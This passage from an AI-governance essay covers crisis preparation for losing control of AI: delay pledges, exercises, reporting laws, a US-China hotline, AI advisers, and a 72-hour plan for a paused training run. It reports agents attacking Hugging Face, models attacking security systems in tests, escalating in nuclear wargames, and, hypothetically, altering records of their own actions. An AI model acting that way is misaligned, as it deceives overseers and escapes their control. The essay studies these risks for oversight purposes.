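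Anthropic has since held back training without the pledge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that on 30 November the company promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic would extend the delay to its next training run if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The waiting period is a promising rule because it gives people time to examine a model and leaves the conclusion to them. But Anthropic can shorten it, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that the company faces pressure from investors after its November stock market debut.

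Rules are harder to weaken when someone outside management has some authority over them. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. A company could also promise not to weaken a safeguard while one of its models is close to the threshold that triggers it. Nobody has shown that a company would keep such a promise, but a breach would be easy to notice.

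### What exercises can show

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials or executives in an invented crisis while a facilitator tells them what happens next. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour exercise in June 2024, in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a security incident involving an AI system. In January 2025, after a second exercise, the agency published a guide to how companies and government should share information about such incidents.

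In another exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, players lead governments and AI companies through several years of competition. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their colleagues reported in 2024 that, across 43 games, races between players often made the situation less stable, agreements were hard to sustain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. In a 2025 RAND exercise called *Robot Insurgency*, players acted as senior American officials facing cyberattacks. They had to work out whether a foreign state or an uncontrolled AI was responsible, and their choice of response depended heavily on the answer.

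An exercise can expose a gap in a plan. If two agencies each think during an exercise that the other is responsible for calling the developer, they would probably make the same mistake in an emergency. But success in an exercise is much weaker evidence that a plan works, because the designers decide how the AI behaves. If they assume that cutting power to one data centre stops it, every team that cuts the power will succeed. Players also know nobody will get hurt, and most exercises have no comparison group.

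A controlled trial like the one of surgical checklists would compare people with and without a prepared plan. It would show whether the plan helped them notice facts and divide the work, but not whether a real AI would behave like the one invented for the trial.

Some drills don't need a fictional AI. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a company can phone the person with authority to stop a training run, then measure how long it takes until the computers stop.

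### Who hears about an incident, and when?

Incident reporting is supposed to give officials facts while they can still use them. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours.

Fifteen days gives a company time to investigate, but OpenAI's agents organized the attack on Hugging Face in only days. A report that arrives after two weeks is too late to stop such an attack, though it can help prevent the next one. California's loss-of-control category also covers only incidents that cause death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count unless it fits another category.

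Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and can examine its models and records before anything goes wrong. Their access should save time because investigators who arrive after an incident first have to learn how the company works. At Fukushima, ministers learned of TEPCO's video link to the plant only after they went to the company's headquarters on the fourth day. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

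That finding shows that outsiders can publish something important about a company they are assessing, but not that they would improve a hurried decision. Evaluators may lack the authority to stop anything, and they depend on the company for access. They should therefore have a written right to warn the board and the government directly.

Companies also need emergency plans for losing control of a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls", while Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology called technical kill switches redundant. A kill switch stops only the computers the company controls. If agents have moved to rented servers, someone has to know which cloud providers to call and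 what evidence they will want before they cut off a customer. Companies have to work this out before the emergency, as banks do with resolution plans.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

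If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a badly configured test, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

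The two governments had made little visible progress by late November, and none of the reports cited here describes a working channel. On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal under development. When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen a week later, Xi called for more communication on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

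A direct line between governments helps only if someone answers it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages between them had moved slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The caller also has to be believable, since a real attacker would also say "This was an accident." The Americans would be more convincing if they also sent the addresses of the servers the agents were using, so that China could block them, because an attacker would not want to give those away. Governments may hesitate to share such details. Caroline Zier, who works on national security at OpenAI, has urged American negotiators to consider what information they can expect in return. The two sides could agree in advance which details each would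 send in the first hour.

### What could an AI adviser add?

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before progress speeds up. A language model can summarize thousands of pages overnight and draft a dozen options in minutes. In the hidden-profile experiment by Córdova and colleagues, a chatbot helped more groups choose the right job candidate.

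Models have also become good forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. It scored forecasts by their squared error, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute's trend line projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so newer ones may already have done so. But these questions had clear answers and often plenty of past data, and there is much less data on whether a new kind of model will escape during its next week of training.

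Wargames come closer to testing crisis judgment. In 2024, Max Lamparth and his colleagues compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and some were more inclined to use force. When a model simulated a discussion among players, the simulated players agreed far too easily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, which newer models have since replaced.

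Newer models reason better but are still not reliably cautious. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline. The games had no human teams for comparison, and their rules may have encouraged escalation. Still, anyone planning to use a model as a crisis adviser should test it in scenarios that have deadlines.

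### When the machine is too convincing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A minister who has had one briefing on AI may therefore be especially likely to trust it too much. The participants were members of the public who faced no real danger, so officers might behave differently.

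Telling someone to check an AI's advice does not necessarily improve decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. An official overrules it in half of the 15 cases where it is wrong, but also in 10% of the cases where it is right. She corrects 7.5 mistakes and makes 8.5 new ones, so she would have done slightly better by always agreeing. Human review is useful when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, or when she concentrates on the few errors that would do the most harm.

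Leaders also can't judge advice by how convincing it is. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study of almost 77,000 people, by some of the same researchers, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Neither study tested cabinets or company boards, who may be harder to persuade. As a precaution, leaders could have an AI adviser list its evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

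The problem is worse when the decision concerns the adviser itself, or a model very like it. OpenAI tested whether models given a very hard task would attack nearby security systems. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour in internal tests, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

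Asking several copies of one model adds little protection against mistakes. If five independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time, but five copies that all make the same mistakes are still right only 80% of the time. Leaders who have to decide about a model should get advice from another developer's model and have people read some of the original records.

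### Seventy-two hours to decide about a training run

Suppose that at 9.00 on a Tuesday, a laboratory's monitoring system reports that agents in a training run have altered records of their own actions. The on-call manager has standing authority to pause any run for 72 hours, which costs $2 million a day. The leaders have until 9.00 on Friday to decide whether to resume the run or halt it. If they don't decide, it stays paused.

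| Time | Step | What people do | Evidence or judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9.00–10.00 (1 hour) | Pause | The manager saves the model, stops the run and cuts its network access. The leaders name one person to decide. | Judgment, with examples from Berlin and Cuba |
| Tuesday 10.00 to Wednesday 12.00 (26 hours) | Facts | Each team writes down what it has seen, including old alarms, before anyone says what to do. | Strong evidence that groups miss facts only one member knows; judgment that written lists fix this |
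| Wednesday 12.00–18.00 (6 hours) | Options | The group describes at least four options. The leader does not state a preference. | Evidence from experiments on directive leaders |
| Wednesday 18.00 to Thursday 15.00 (21 hours) | Challenge | Someone who sincerely doubts the favourite option argues against it. An outside evaluator examines the same records. The group runs premortems on halting and on resuming. | Evidence for sincere dissent; judgment for the evaluator and the premortems |
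| Thursday 15.00–18.00 (3 hours) | Choice | The named person decides and writes down the reasons, and what would change the decision. | Judgment |
| Thursday 18.00 to Friday 9.00 (15 hours) | Review | Everyone sleeps. A meeting at 7.30 hears any remaining doubts, then staff repeat their instructions back. | Evidence for sleep; judgment for the meeting |

Fact-finding gets the most time because the leaders can't compare options sensibly until they know how far the problem has spread. A model from another developer could sort the records on Tuesday night. Staff should then check a random sample of 200 records that the model labeled clean. If 2% of all the records labeled clean had been altered, staff would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one.

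The schedule includes three nights of sleep. In a study by Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer (2000), people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on some tests as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. The leaders should hand over to deputies at night rather than all stay up.

By Wednesday evening, the staff have traced the first altered record to nine days before the pause. The leaders can resume as before, resume without network access, go back to a copy of the model from before the change, or halt until they understand the cause. Most of them favour going back, which means repeating nine days of training at a cost of $18 million. They estimate that going back would cut the chance of an escape from 5% to 1%, and that an escape would do $1 billion of harm. On those figures, it would prevent $40 million of harm on average. It would be worth the cost as long as it cut the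 risk by at least 1.8 percentage points.

The percentages are guesses, so the challenge stage should focus on them. On Thursday the dissenter points out that nobody knows why the agents began altering records, so they might do it again after the same nine days. The leaders then estimate that going back would cut the risk only to 4%, which is worth $10 million and no longer justifies the cost by itself. They decide to halt the run for two weeks, at a cost of $28 million, while staff look for the cause. The halt is worthwhile if they think it will cut the risk by more than 2.8 percentage points. They also agree that if the agents alter another record after training resumes, the on-call manager will pause the run again without waiting for a meeting.
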